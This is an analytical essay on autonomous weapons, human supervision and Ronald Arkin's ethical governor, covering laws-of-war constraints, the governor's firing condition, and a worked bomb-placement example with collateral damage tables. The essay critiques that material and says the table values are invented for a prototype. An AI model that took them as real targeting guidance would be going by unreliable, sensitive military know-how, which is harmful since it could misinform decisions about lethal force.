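# Human supervision of autonomous weapons with built-in ethical constraints

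## Autonomous weapons, programmed constraints and human supervision

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Some engineers propose to write the laws of war into the software of such weapons, as rules that would prevent unlawful attacks even when the mission called for them. Whether good rules would make human supervision unnecessary depends largely on the cases they do not handle.

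One such rule might forbid an armed drone to fire within 500 metres of a hospital. The drone carries a map of hospitals and searches a district for enemy armoured vehicles. Overnight, the staff of a shelled hospital have moved their patients into a school gymnasium, which the map shows as an ordinary building. When an armoured vehicle stops outside, the drone fires, because its map shows no hospital within 500 metres. The software worked as its programmers intended, but they had not considered that patients might be moved to a building not marked as a hospital.

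The drone's rule doesn't protect hospitals missing from its map, and it can protect a mapped hospital more than the law does. Suppose soldiers drive a rocket launcher into the grounds of a mapped hospital and start shooting from there. The drone holds its fire, but international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, allows an attack under some conditions. *Reaffirming IHL’s specific protection of hospitals* (Rao and Breitegger, 2025) explains that a hospital loses its special protection only if someone uses it for "acts harmful to the enemy" outside its humanitarian work, the attacker gives a warning, and the warning goes unheeded. Military necessity never excuses a missing warning. Even after an unheeded warning, the attacker must establish that the hospital meets the legal definition of a military objective, and must still limit the harm to patients. No treaty defines "acts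 harmful to the enemy". When in doubt, according to *The protection of hospitals during armed conflicts* by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), attackers should presume that no such acts are taking place.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Crude and sophisticated autonomous weapons work in the same basic way. Sensors pick up heat, shape, movement or a radar signal. The weapon compares the reading with a stored "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle, and strikes if they match. The person who activates the weapon therefore does not choose, and probably will not know, exactly what will set it off, or when and where. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) treats this ignorance as the source of most of the legal difficulties.

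A weapon can be autonomous without artificial intelligence. Landmines are autonomous weapons, and so are the guns that many warships carry to shoot down incoming missiles, when their crews set them to automatic. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that a drone may leave every decision about force to a remote operator, in which case it is not an autonomous weapon. A missile that only steers itself to a target a person has picked is not one either. The Israeli Harpy is a clearer example of an autonomous weapon. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes how it can spend up to two and a half hours searching over hundreds of kilometres for enemy radars that nobody has located in advance.

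The essay *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) objects that critics adopt a definition this broad and then ignore most of the weapons it covers. The objection has some merit. The ICRC itself reports that militaries typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and that a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. It also sees these restrictions loosening. But past use under these restrictions provides limited evidence about an unsupervised weapon in a city.

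Governments have argued about autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two years drawing up an international instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they left open whether it will be legally binding.

### Approving, supervising and setting limits

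People can control a weapon at three different points, and those who argue about "human control" often misunderstand each other because they have different points in mind.

A person can approve each attack. The machine may find the target and recommend a strike, but it does not strike until a person agrees. A weapon that always works this way is not autonomous under the definition above.

A person can instead supervise the weapon, watching it operate with the power to intervene. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) gives a common definition of these "human-on-the-loop" weapons: robots that select targets and deliver force while an operator can override them. If the operator does nothing, for example because they have fallen asleep, a supervised weapon keeps firing, whereas a weapon that needs approval to attack does not fire.

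Supervision depends on operators having enough time to act. Scharre explains that the Phalanx, a US Navy gun for shooting down missiles, has a fully automatic mode because enough missiles arriving at once would overwhelm human operators. Supervision also depends on a working radio link, without which only the built-in constraints limit what the weapon does. Scharre notes that the United States has acknowledged Russian jamming of its drones' communications in Syria, and he argues that militaries will have to program what a drone may do when it loses its link.

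A person can also set limits beforehand, choosing the type of target, the area and the duration, and then let the weapon run. The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons* attributes to the Dutch the view that this can be enough control. On this view, if people fix the targeting criteria and the machine is reliable, many missions could go ahead without real-time monitoring or a button to confirm or abort. Opponents call this "set and forget" and deny that it is control. The ICRC's legal argument supports their position: an attacker must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful, so instructions issued in advance cannot be sufficient on their own. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* likewise holds that earlier human input cannot substitute for control during use. The same dispute arises in the debate on "meaningful human control",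 a proposed standard under which people must have enough understanding, time and power over an attack for the decision to be truly theirs.

Military writers usually describe a human as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. The shorthand is handy, but its meaning depends on how the loop is defined. *Principles into Practice* gives the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile. The pilot identifies a hostile aircraft and launches the missile, which flies to a set volume of airspace, switches on its own radar and homes in. A human is in the loop if it includes the launch, but not if it covers only the final guidance. A commentary in War on the Rocks suggests it may be time to drop these terms, partly because they falsely imply continuous human oversight.

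### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Three principles of IHL supply most of the rules that engineers would want to build in.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. An attacker may target a tank but not the ambulance behind it. The principle also protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight.

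Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Destroying an apartment block to kill one sentry would violate this rule.

Precautions in attack require attackers to verify the target, choose the means that will harm civilians least, give warning where circumstances permit, and cancel or suspend the attack if the facts change. For example, a crew about to destroy a bridge must wait if a school bus drives onto it and a minute's delay would sacrifice no military advantage.

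Some parts of distinction are fairly easy to write as rules. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that, in a war between regular armies, much of distinction consists of recognising objects such as tanks, fighter jets and bunkers. The ICRC concedes much of this for military objectives "by nature", such as warships and radars, whose military role hardly varies. A weapon that responds to the signature of an enemy submarine is unlikely to hit a merchant ship. Rules are harder to write for objects that are military only because of their present use. A utility truck full of soldiers looks much like one full of refugees, and the soldiers' truck may cease to be a lawful target when they climb out.

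People are even harder to classify, and the two sides disagree about whether a machine could recognize surrender. The essay points out that the law protects a soldier who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, so the attacker does not have to guess what the soldier is thinking. A dropped rifle and raised hands form a pattern, which machines can learn. The ICRC worries that a soldier laying down a weapon may look, to a sensor, like one about to shoulder it. Governments themselves disagree about whether a white flag means surrender or a request to talk. How often a machine would get this wrong, in smoke and at a distance, is an empirical question that a close reading of the treaty will not settle.

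Proportionality is the hardest constraint to specify. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* imagines an enemy command centre in a city, usually with five to ten civilians inside, and supposes that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. A computer could then apply a simple test: permit an attack only if H ≤ T, where H is the number of civilian deaths the attacker expects and T is the most that the target could justify. But the essay assumes the figure of twenty for the sake of argument, and no treaty supplies such a number. T depends on what the command centre is worth to the enemy that day, and the ICRC notes that the advantage of destroying identical objects changes as the wider campaign does. H is not a simple count either, because it has to include foreseeable indirect harm, such as the effects of a damaged power supply.

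Some precautions, such as "abort if a person enters the blast area", can be written as rules, but "do everything feasible" cannot, because what is feasible depends on the other weapons, information and time the commander has. In the command-centre example, the attacker can choose between a bomb, which would kill everyone in the building, and a small autonomous drone, which would kill the soldiers and probably three to five civilians whose mops or telephones it mistakes for guns. The essay concludes that the law would require the drone. The ICRC stresses an opposing case, in which a weapon acts too fast for anyone to intervene and another feasible weapon would allow intervention and spare civilians. The attacker may then have to use the other weapon. Both conclusions could be right, but a constraint inside the weapon could not reach either of them, because the choice is whether to launch that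 weapon in the first place.

The ICRC and the essay agree that these duties fall on people and cannot be transferred to a machine, but they disagree about how much a person must foresee. The ICRC counts each target the weapon selects and strikes as a separate attack that began at activation, so the commander must be satisfied in advance about every possible strike. The essay considers the one attack on the command centre and treats whatever the drone does afterwards as the execution of a process, much as a shell follows its trajectory.

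### Rules, limits and training

"Constraint" can refer to different kinds of mechanism, of which the most familiar is the explicit rule. *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) lists ten such rules. One blocks an attack that the laws of war forbid, and another calls on a human operator when an attack is merely not forbidden. Under a third, the weapon holds fire on a target that has surrendered but keeps tracking it. The best-known design of this kind is Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, a component that checks each proposed lethal action against a set of constraints and can block it.

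*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) explains why constraints are attractive. Ordinary rules typically specify which actions a machine may take in which context, while constraints specify what must not happen, and a machine that satisfies them will, with mathematical certainty, never reach the forbidden state. According to the paper, however, distinction and proportionality are fundamentally difficult to turn into constraints. The certainty also covers only the machine's internal picture of the world, which in the drone's case did not include the hospital in the gymnasium.

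Physical and operational limits require the weapon to understand much less about its surroundings. A commander can confine it to a stretch of open sea, set it to deactivate after twenty minutes, cap the number of strikes, or restrict it to radars. The weapon does not have to recognise civilians if none can be there. The ICRC relies heavily on such limits because they reduce the number of possible strikes until a person can realistically assess them all beforehand. Their weakness is that conditions within them may change after launch, for instance when a fishing boat sails into the area.

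Engineers can also train a learning system on examples so that it holds fire when it detects, for instance, a red cross or a gesture of surrender. In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, Galliott proposes using AI in this way to prevent attacks on protected symbols and sites and on people signalling surrender. Such a system may handle variations that nobody listed, but nobody can inspect it to find the rule it follows. The ICRC argues that using a weapon whose output users cannot understand, predict or explain amounts to firing blind, and that learning after activation makes the problem worse. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* answers that a weapon need only be predictable enough for the particular mission.

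In practice the types mix. "Never fire near a hospital" is an explicit rule, but if the drone finds hospitals with a trained image classifier instead of a map, the rule is only as reliable as the classifier. The classifier also needs something visible to detect, and Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues warn in *A next generation protective emblem* that the visibility of the protective emblem has not kept pace with technology.

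### When a constraint is exceeded

A weapon can end up outside its constraints in three ways. First, it may break the rule. If the enemy feeds the drone a false satellite position, the drone may fire 200 metres from a hospital while its software calculates the distance as 700 metres. Second, the rule may not cover the situation. At the gymnasium, the drone followed the rule but still hit a building full of patients. Third, a person may override the rule, for example by ordering the drone to fire on the rocket launcher in the hospital grounds.

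The supervisor's role differs in each of these cases. When the drone breaks its rule or meets a case the rule does not cover, the supervisor is a safeguard, provided that he or she notices in time and knows something the drone's sensors have missed. When someone sets the rule aside, that person removes the protection. Doing so may be lawful if the warning has been given and the other conditions are met, or it may be a war crime. An override, meaning a human instruction that reverses the machine's decision to fire or to hold fire, can therefore prevent an unlawful attack or cause one.

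A harder problem is that an attack can satisfy every constraint programmed into a weapon and still be wrong. Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes being on an Afghan mountaintop with a sniper team when a girl of five or six circled them with some goats. The soldiers later realised that she had been reporting on them by radio, and Taliban fighters arrived soon after. Scharre says the idea of shooting her never came up, although he thinks it would have been legal because whether someone is a lawful target depends on what they do, whatever their age. His legal reading is open to argument, but *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* also lists acting as a lookout among the acts that can make a civilian lose protection. A machine built to follow the law as Scharre reads it would have treated the girl as a target.

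Programmers could add a rule against shooting children, and probably should. But they would be adding it because someone had told them about the girl, and no one knows how many other lawful acts a decent soldier would refuse to commit.

It is unclear whether a human supervisor would do better in such cases. The Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop* predicts that some situations will exceed what data-driven analysis can handle, and cites the Russian officer whose refusal narrowly averted a nuclear launch. This is a single case, memorable because the officer was right. Soldiers also misidentify targets and commit crimes, and Scharre reports the argument that machines may eventually do better than people in war, as self-driving cars may on the road. Evidence could in principle settle whether people or machines do better, and the answer may differ between shooting down missiles and shooting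 at people.

Evidence of that sort would not settle whether supervision matters apart from the lives it saves. Even if the records showed that supervised and unsupervised weapons killed the same number of civilians, some people would still hold that there is something wrong with letting a machine kill when nobody can stop it, and that the people in its path are owed human supervision even if it saves none of them.

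## The Georgia Tech ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, began work on the ethical governor in 2006 with a three-year, $300,000 grant from the US Army Research Office. Communications of the ACM reports that this was far less than any of his earlier defence grants. Arkin told The New York Times in November 2008 that he was testing the hypothesis that "intelligent robots can behave more ethically in the battlefield than humans currently can". His publisher uses the quotation to introduce his book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*.

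The governor takes its name from the device that kept James Watt's steam engine running within safe bounds. It sits between the robot's behavioural controller, which proposes attacks, and the weapons. It can allow an attack, change the weapon or the firing position, or block the attack. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, call this a deliberate bottleneck that forces a "second opinion" before the robot kills anyone.

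### Soldiers as the standard of comparison

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin hypothesizes only that the machine can behave better than soldiers do, and he says he expects it to make mistakes.

Much of his evidence about soldiers comes from a 2006 survey by an Army mental health team in Iraq, which 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines answered anonymously. About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect, and 17% would have treated every noncombatant as an insurgent. 45% of the soldiers and 60% of the marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely as calmer ones to mistreat noncombatants, which matters to Arkin because a robot does not get angry.

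These figures are troubling, but few of them concern the firing of weapons, which is what the governor controls. Wood (2007), in *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, reports that "mistreating" meant stealing from someone, damaging property needlessly, or hitting or kicking a person. A governor on a soldier's rifle would have prevented none of these acts. Most of the other answers are about attitudes. The Army's acting surgeon general, Gale Pollock, told reporters that the troops who had such thoughts had not acted on them. That cannot be entirely true, since one in ten admitted to mistreatment, but she was right that an attitude is weak evidence of an unlawful shooting.

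Arkin's older sources have similar problems. He cites a study of Vietnam veterans in which all the men who had been in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8% of those in light combat had seen atrocities or had committed or abetted the murder of noncombatants. The figures don't separate the men who saw such acts from those who took part. He also cites interviews with 400 American soldiers of the Second World War, of whom only 15% had fired at the enemy, but not firing doesn't break the laws of war.

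Soldiers commit massacres, and Arkin is surely right that revenge, fear and frustration help cause them. But to compare soldiers with robots that have a governor, he needs to know how often each would attack unlawfully. He has a rough idea of the rate for soldiers but no measurement for the robots.

He offers six reasons to expect the robot to do better, but no measurement. It need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure. It may have better sensors, and it can combine information from more sources, faster than a person can. It has no anger or fear, and it need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress distort new information to fit what they already believe. A robot working beside soldiers could also watch for violations and report them.

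Several of these reasons support using robots but not letting them decide when to shoot. The operator of a remotely controlled robot can also wait to fire, because nobody dies if the enemy shoots first. Better sensors would help a human gunner too, and a robot can report a war crime without carrying a gun. Only the absence of anger and stressed thinking clearly depends on taking the decision away from a person, though some of the gain in speed may as well. Arkin points out that crews of remotely piloted drones have also been involved in abuses, and he worries that distance numbs people to killing. Don Howard, who defends Arkin's general approach in *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, doubts that distance has this effect. He says drone operators often watch a target for hours and see his wife and children, whereas an artillery officer sees nobody.

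Arkin's example of scenario fulfilment is the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988. William Fleischman, a computer scientist who wants a ban on these weapons, draws the opposite lesson from the incident. In *Just say “no!” to lethal autonomous robotic weapons*, Fleischman (2015) explains that software coordinating the radars of three ships gave the airliner a tag that had belonged, within the previous hour, to a fighter coming in to land. Anyone reading that tag could mistake the airliner for a descending attacker. Both men can be right, because the crew saw the attack they expected and the software gave them grounds to see it. A governor connected to the same software would have received the same misleading tag.

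### From sensors to evidence

The robot's perception software labels each possible target with a class, p, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a value, λ, that measures how certain the label is. Before the mission, someone sets a threshold, τ, for each class. If λ is below τ, the robot may not attack, but it can manoeuvre to get a better look.

A component called the evidence generator then takes these labels, the proposed attack, the map of the mission area and any outside intelligence, and turns them into statements that are either true or false. Examples are "the target is inside the kill zone" and "the target is near a medical facility". It posts the statements to a shared store called the evidence blackboard and recomputes them each time the controller proposes an attack.

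Once λ passes the threshold τ, "target identified" counts as true. The logical checks that follow treat a target that barely passed the same as one that passed easily, so most of the uncertainty is lost at this point.

### What a constraint contains

Each constraint is a small record. This is the one that protects cultural landmarks in the prototype:

| Field | Purpose | Entry for cultural landmarks |
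|---|---|---|
| Type | Forbids or obliges the use of force | Prohibition |
| Origin | Names the source of the rule | Laws of war |
| Activity | Switches the rule on or off for the mission | Active |
| Brief description | Tells the operator which rule applied | Cultural Proximity Prohibition |
| Full description | Gives the text behind the rule | Bans attacks on cultural property, including buildings for religion, art and science |
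| Logical form | States the condition the machine tests | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

Each constraint also has a class, such as proportionality or military necessity, which determines the order in which the software applies the constraints.

The descriptions are for human readers, and the governor uses them to explain why it allowed or stopped an attack. Only the logical form affects what the robot does. In this record, the description forbids an attack on a church, but the formula forbids an attack on any identified target near a church, without saying how near. The formula is more restrictive, so the mismatch would probably do little harm. But a military lawyer who approved the description would have approved a different rule from the one the robot follows.

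The governor stores constraints from the laws of war, which apply to every mission, in long-term memory, and changing them requires special "two-key" permission. It stores rules of engagement, the orders that set when a force may shoot, in short-term memory for a single mission. The governor ignores any constraint whose activity field is set to "inactive", and an operator's override works by changing that field.

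Prohibitions can come from the laws of war or the rules of engagement, but obligations, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged", come only from the rules of engagement.

### The condition for permission to fire

Arkin and his colleagues set out the decision as a short program, which amounts to this condition:

fire ⇔ A ∧ D ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ … ∨ Fₘ) ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₙ) ∧ W

∧, ∨ and ¬ stand for "and", "or" and "not". A is true if the robot has authority to use lethal force, military necessity exists and a person has assumed responsibility. D is true if the robot has identified the target with enough certainty (λ ≥ τ). F₁ to Fₘ are the active prohibitions and O₁ to Oₙ the active obligations. W is true if some weapon on board can destroy the target without unacceptable damage to its surroundings.

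The robot fires if it has authority, has identified the target, would break no prohibition, has at least one obligation to shoot, and has a suitable weapon. A single prohibition outweighs any number of obligations. If any of these conditions fails, the governor suppresses the attack and reports to the robot's planning software which constraint was responsible. The robot then carries on with its mission. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot calls friendly forces to take the target prisoner.

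The governor is stricter than the law because it lets the robot fire only when it has an obligation to, whereas the law permits a soldier to attack an enemy convoy but does not require it. But the robot also lacks the soldier's freedom to hold back, because it shoots whenever an obligation applies and no prohibition does. If its rules of engagement had obliged it to attack enemy lookouts, it would have shot the girl with the goats whom Scharre's sniper team left alone, unless a programmer had anticipated such a case.

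The governor must notify the operator when it blocks an attack, but it can permit one without human approval. The operator is therefore told about an attack the governor wrongly blocks, but may learn of one it wrongly permits only when the robot reports its status afterwards. When the patients are in the gymnasium, the hospital prohibition evaluates to false, so it does not trigger a notification to the operator.

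### Choosing a weapon and a firing position

If no prohibition applies and an obligation does, a component called the collateral damage estimator works out how to attack. For each weapon it has a chance of destroying each kind of target and three radii, within which the weapon kills combatants, kills civilians or damages buildings. Arkin's team made up these values for the prototype. Against a convoy of two to four vehicles they used the following:

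| Weapon | Chance of destroying the convoy | Combatant radius | Civilian radius | Building radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

The estimator also takes into account how much the target matters. In *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, an interview with Weng (2017), Arkin explains that a human assigns the target's military necessity, which the prototype represents on a scale from 1 to 5. Necessity 1 allows no collateral damage, 2 allows low damage, 3 and 4 allow medium damage, and 5 allows high damage. These limits are hypothetical as well.

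The search then runs as follows:

1. Take the weapon most likely to destroy the target.
2. Go through the release positions from which it would do so, and reject any that would violate a prohibition.
3. Estimate the casualties and damage from each remaining position, and keep the position with the lowest total.
4. If that total is acceptable for the target's necessity, attack. Otherwise take a less effective weapon and return to step 2. If no weapon is left, hold fire.

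Suppose a convoy has stopped with a hospital 1,200 feet to its west, an apartment block 1,200 feet to its north and a taxi 600 feet to its south. The hospital holds 200 people, the block 150, and the taxi only its driver. The target's necessity is 2, and "low" damage means no more than two civilian deaths. All of these figures are illustrative, while the blast radii are the ones in the table. To keep the sums simple, everyone inside the civilian radius dies. The estimator begins with the GBU-12 and tries three points of impact:

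| Point of impact | To convoy | To hospital | To apartments | To taxi | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 ft west of the convoy | 800 ft | 400 ft | 1,442 ft | 1,000 ft | Forbidden: damages the hospital |
| On the convoy | 0 ft | 1,200 ft | 1,200 ft | 600 ft | 351 civilian deaths: too many |
| 700 ft east and 700 ft south | 990 ft | 2,025 ft | 2,025 ft | 707 ft | 1 civilian death: allowed |

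The last point lies √(700² + 700²) ≈ 990 feet from the convoy, just inside the bomb's 1,000-foot combatant radius. It lies √(1,900² + 700²) ≈ 2,025 feet from each building, just outside the 2,000-foot civilian radius. The robot drops its bomb there, destroys the convoy and kills the taxi driver.

A Hellfire aimed at the convoy would have spared the driver, who is far outside its 20-foot civilian radius. The estimator never evaluates a Hellfire because it starts with the weapon most likely to succeed and stops at the first one that passes. It looks for the least harmful position for a given weapon, but not for the least harmful weapon. One Hellfire has only a 20% chance of destroying the convoy, and four would have a 1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59% chance if each had an independent 20% chance, compared with 90% for the bomb. Under the rule on precautions, an attacker should consider whether that difference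 is worth the driver's life, but the algorithm settles this by its search order.

### What the simulations tested

Arkin's team ran the governor in MissionLab, their laboratory's own simulation software, and their report describes two scenarios. A simulated drone with four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs patrols a fixed route. It may attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside two kill zones, and the military necessity is set to 2. The researchers programmed the controller to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to stop.

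In the first scenario, the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, and the controller orders an attack. The governor classifies the cemetery as a cultural landmark, so the prohibition in the table above applies and the drone does not fire.

In the second, a convoy has stopped between a hospital, an apartment block and a taxi. The worked example borrows this layout. At first no prohibition applies and the system is under an obligation to attack convoys, so the estimator starts its search. It rejects one release point for the GBU-12 because the blast would damage the hospital, and chooses another that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi. According to the report, no release point would have eliminated the risk to civilians. That may be true of the GBU-12, but by the report's own radii, a Hellfire would have endangered the taxi only if the taxi was parked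 almost among the military vehicles.

In one scenario, nearness to a cemetery is enough to stop an attack, while in the other, the convoy "in close proximity" to the hospital remains a target as long as the blast leaves the hospital intact. The law gives no reason to protect the dead more carefully than patients, and the difference probably comes from the way somebody wrote the rules. The hospital rule is also too strict, because under it a hospital may "in no circumstances" be the object of attack, and the rule as listed has no exception for a hospital that soldiers are using to launch rockets.

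In both scenarios, the drone has correctly identified the enemy, with confidence, before the governor does anything. Arkin and his colleagues acknowledge that this is a major assumption of their research. They showed that the governor applies its rules properly to true statements, which was worth checking but was the easy part. Their report describes no trial with a mislabelled civilian, an outdated map or an enemy who tries to fool the sensors, and no flight by a real aircraft. They also did not compare the governor's performance with that of soldiers in the same scenarios, which would have been the obvious way to test the hypothesis. Arkin told Weng that he built the prototype to prove a concept and did not intend anyone to field it.

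### Telling fighters from civilians

When Human Rights Watch first called for a ban on autonomous weapons, it argued that machines cannot tell combatants from noncombatants. If they can't, the governor's other checks are of little use, because they all depend on how the target is classified.

Arkin lists target discrimination among the "daunting problems remaining". He answers partly that sensors will improve and partly that a robot can wait because it doesn't fear for its life. He also wants to confine such robots to narrow missions in high-intensity wars between states, and to keep them out of counter-insurgency. Howard adds that the difficulty depends on the task. A large red cross painted on a roof is easy to recognise, and the British Brimstone missile needs only to tell tanks from passenger vehicles inside a set area.

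The restriction to wars between states supports Arkin's case more than the better sensors do. A classifier might label 95% of fighters and 95% of civilians correctly. On a battlefield where half the people are fighters, 95% of those it labeled as fighters would be fighters. In a town of 10,000 people, 100 of them fighters, it would correctly label 95 fighters but mislabel 495 civilians, so 84% of the people it labeled as fighters would be civilians. The correct λ for someone labeled as a fighter in the town would be about 0.16, and the robot would never shoot. But if the software kept reporting its laboratory score of 0.95, it could pass a threshold that looked very cautious, and the governor could not detect the error.

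Arkin's example of a narrow mission is clearing a building, which sounds more like the town than the battlefield. He might reply that a robot can enter a room and shoot only at a person who shoots first, an advantage that even Fleischman grants. The robot could then rely on what people do, without having to work out who they are. That seems a good reply for an enemy with a rifle in a room, but it hardly applies to a drone looking down at a convoy.

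### Computing proportionality

Critics also doubt that proportionality can be calculated. Fleischman quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro, who calls the laws of armed conflict, just war theory and rules of engagement together a "hodge-podge of laws, rules, heuristics, and principles". Asaro thinks they mainly serve to make people think about what they are doing, and do not dictate what to do in a particular situation.

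Arkin replies that he never set out to encode all the laws of war, only the rules that matter to a narrow mission. For clearing a room, these would include not shooting civilians or people who have surrendered. A human supplies the value of the target.

This reply concedes a lot. In the test H ≤ T, the governor estimates the civilian deaths, H, and a person decides the limit, T. Estimating H is hard, but it is the kind of task computers do. Setting T requires the legal judgement, which a person makes before the mission by choosing a number from 1 to 5. A bridge may deserve a 4 in the morning and a 1 in the afternoon, after the enemy column has crossed it. Unless someone stays in touch with the robot and changes the number, it will attack the bridge in the afternoon under the morning's limit. The scale also has a fault at its upper end. Necessity 5 permits high collateral damage, and the prototype's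 table has no category for damage too high to permit. Arkin's team invented the table for a demonstration, so it would be unfair to hold them to it, but any real table would need an upper limit, and someone would have to justify it.

Fleischman also cites a mathematical argument. Englert and colleagues constructed an artificial case in which a robot must choose between a good and a bad option but provably cannot compute which is which, because that would require solving the halting problem. The halting problem is to decide, for any computer program, whether it will ever stop running, and no algorithm can solve it in general. The proof may trouble people who want a machine with complete moral understanding, though soldiers cannot solve the halting problem either. It does not affect the governor, whose prototype checks a finite list of true-or-false statements and always finishes. If the evidence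 is missing, the robot can decline to shoot.

A more ordinary but much stronger objection is that nobody can write a rule for every contingency. Howard accepts this, and he and others want to supplement Arkin's rules with neural networks that learn moral habits from experience, much as children do. Arkin objects that nobody could see how such a network reached a decision, and that its operator could not reliably predict what it would do. He also kept learning out of the military design because he feared the robot would begin to generalise about targets in the field. Howard answers that people are unpredictable too and mostly invent their justifications afterwards. That is true, but an army can question, retrain or court-martial a soldier, and thousands of robots running the same network would share its bad habits. Arkin's argument is stronger for weapons, although his design leaves the robot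 with only the rules it was given when it meets an unforeseen case.

Another of Fleischman's technical worries is that large software projects go wrong. He compares the governor to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s from which the computer scientist David Parnas resigned in protest. The prototype is small, but the perception software, maps and data links that feed it would be enormous, and the governor could process an error from any of them as fact.

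### Does the research make these weapons respectable?

Fleischman objects mainly on moral grounds. He calls the governor an "ethical smoke-screen" that legitimises the development of robotic weapons, and says engineers should refuse to work on it. He suspects the project eases the consciences of the people who take the money. More importantly, he thinks it would lead to more wars, because a country that risks only machines will fight more readily. A robot that kills fewer civilians in each war could therefore still increase the total number killed.

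Arkin's general answer, which he had already given in 2010, was that wars will continue and armies will put autonomous robots in them whatever roboticists do, so somebody should try to make the robots obey the law. He added that he hoped nobody would ever need such robots. Fleischman doesn't accept that the weapons are inevitable, and cites the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which 162 countries had ratified by 2014, though not the United States or China.

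More frequent wars could cancel the benefit of governed robots, but nobody can yet calculate whether they would. If the robots cut civilian deaths per war by a fraction r, the benefit disappears once wars become r/(1 − r) more frequent. It would take 25% more wars to cancel a 20% cut, and twice as many wars to cancel a 50% cut. Fleischman offers the invasion of Iraq as an example of technological confidence making war easier to start, but one example can't show how much more frequent wars would become. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) reports an online survey by Arkin's own project in which 69% of respondents thought that robots would make wars easier to start, and 56% found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life. The typical respondent was a young Western man who liked robots. Two thirds of respondents also wanted robots to meet higher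 ethical standards than soldiers, which goes beyond Arkin's hypothesis.

*Algorithmic moral control of war robots* argues that the metaphor of a governor is dangerously misleading and that Arkin overlooks a fundamental clash of interests. The owner of a steam engine has every reason to leave the governor alone because he does not want the engine to explode. An army, however, wants to hit its targets, and it also chooses the threshold τ, grades the military necessity and decides which rules of engagement are active. It could make the robot far more permissive without changing any law in long-term memory.

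That argument seems better than the smoke-screen argument. An engineer's motives have no bearing on whether the software works, and if it did work, refusing to build it could lead to civilian deaths. But hearing that a robot has an ethical governor would reassure the public whether or not the governor worked, and outsiders would have no way to see how the army had set it. Fleischman also objects that soldiers owe their enemies enough respect not to leave the decision to kill them to a machine. That objection would apply no matter how the governor was set or how well it performed.

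### Work since the prototype

Arkin's military project ended in about 2010. He told Communications of the ACM that when he handed it in, he got little or no feedback from the Defense Department and did not know whether the department would ever use the design.

His group went on to build an "intervening ethical governor" for people with early Parkinson's disease and their carers. Patients can lose the movement in their faces, which harms these relationships. The governor runs on a robot that watches a patient and a carer and steps in when, for example, one of them starts to shout. Its rules come from occupational therapy guidelines instead of the laws of war. By February 2017 the group was testing it with volunteers aged 50 or over, but not yet with patients. This work at least involved observing real people, and it is some evidence that the architecture can serve in other fields. We can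 infer very little about weapons from it, because a mistaken interruption is much easier to put right than a mistaken attack.

Other writers have mostly continued the argument. Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis (2019), in *The Future of War*, assess the case for and against autonomous weapons, especially those that decide within an ethical code. Howard, writing in or after 2023, concedes that parts of Arkin's architecture are out of date but defends the view that a robot need only do better than the average soldier. He thinks such a robot would have prevented the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015, because its rules would have included the coordinates of hospitals. It might have, if someone had loaded the right coordinates before that flight and no one had overridden its refusal to fire. Neither work repeats the 2009 simulations or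 tests the governor with real sensors.

Howard proposes a way to get the missing evidence. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions already obliges states to review whether a new weapon would be lawful. He would have experts specify what each kind of autonomous weapon must be able to recognise, and its makers would then have to demonstrate these abilities in realistic trials. A checkpoint sentry would have to recognise far more than an anti-tank missile. Two years before Arkin's interview with Weng, Fleischman had complained that advocates of testing never say where such a weapon could be tested under the conditions of war. A staged village would be a start, with actors who could be told to do things the programmers had not thought of.

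## What happens when a constraint is broken or set aside

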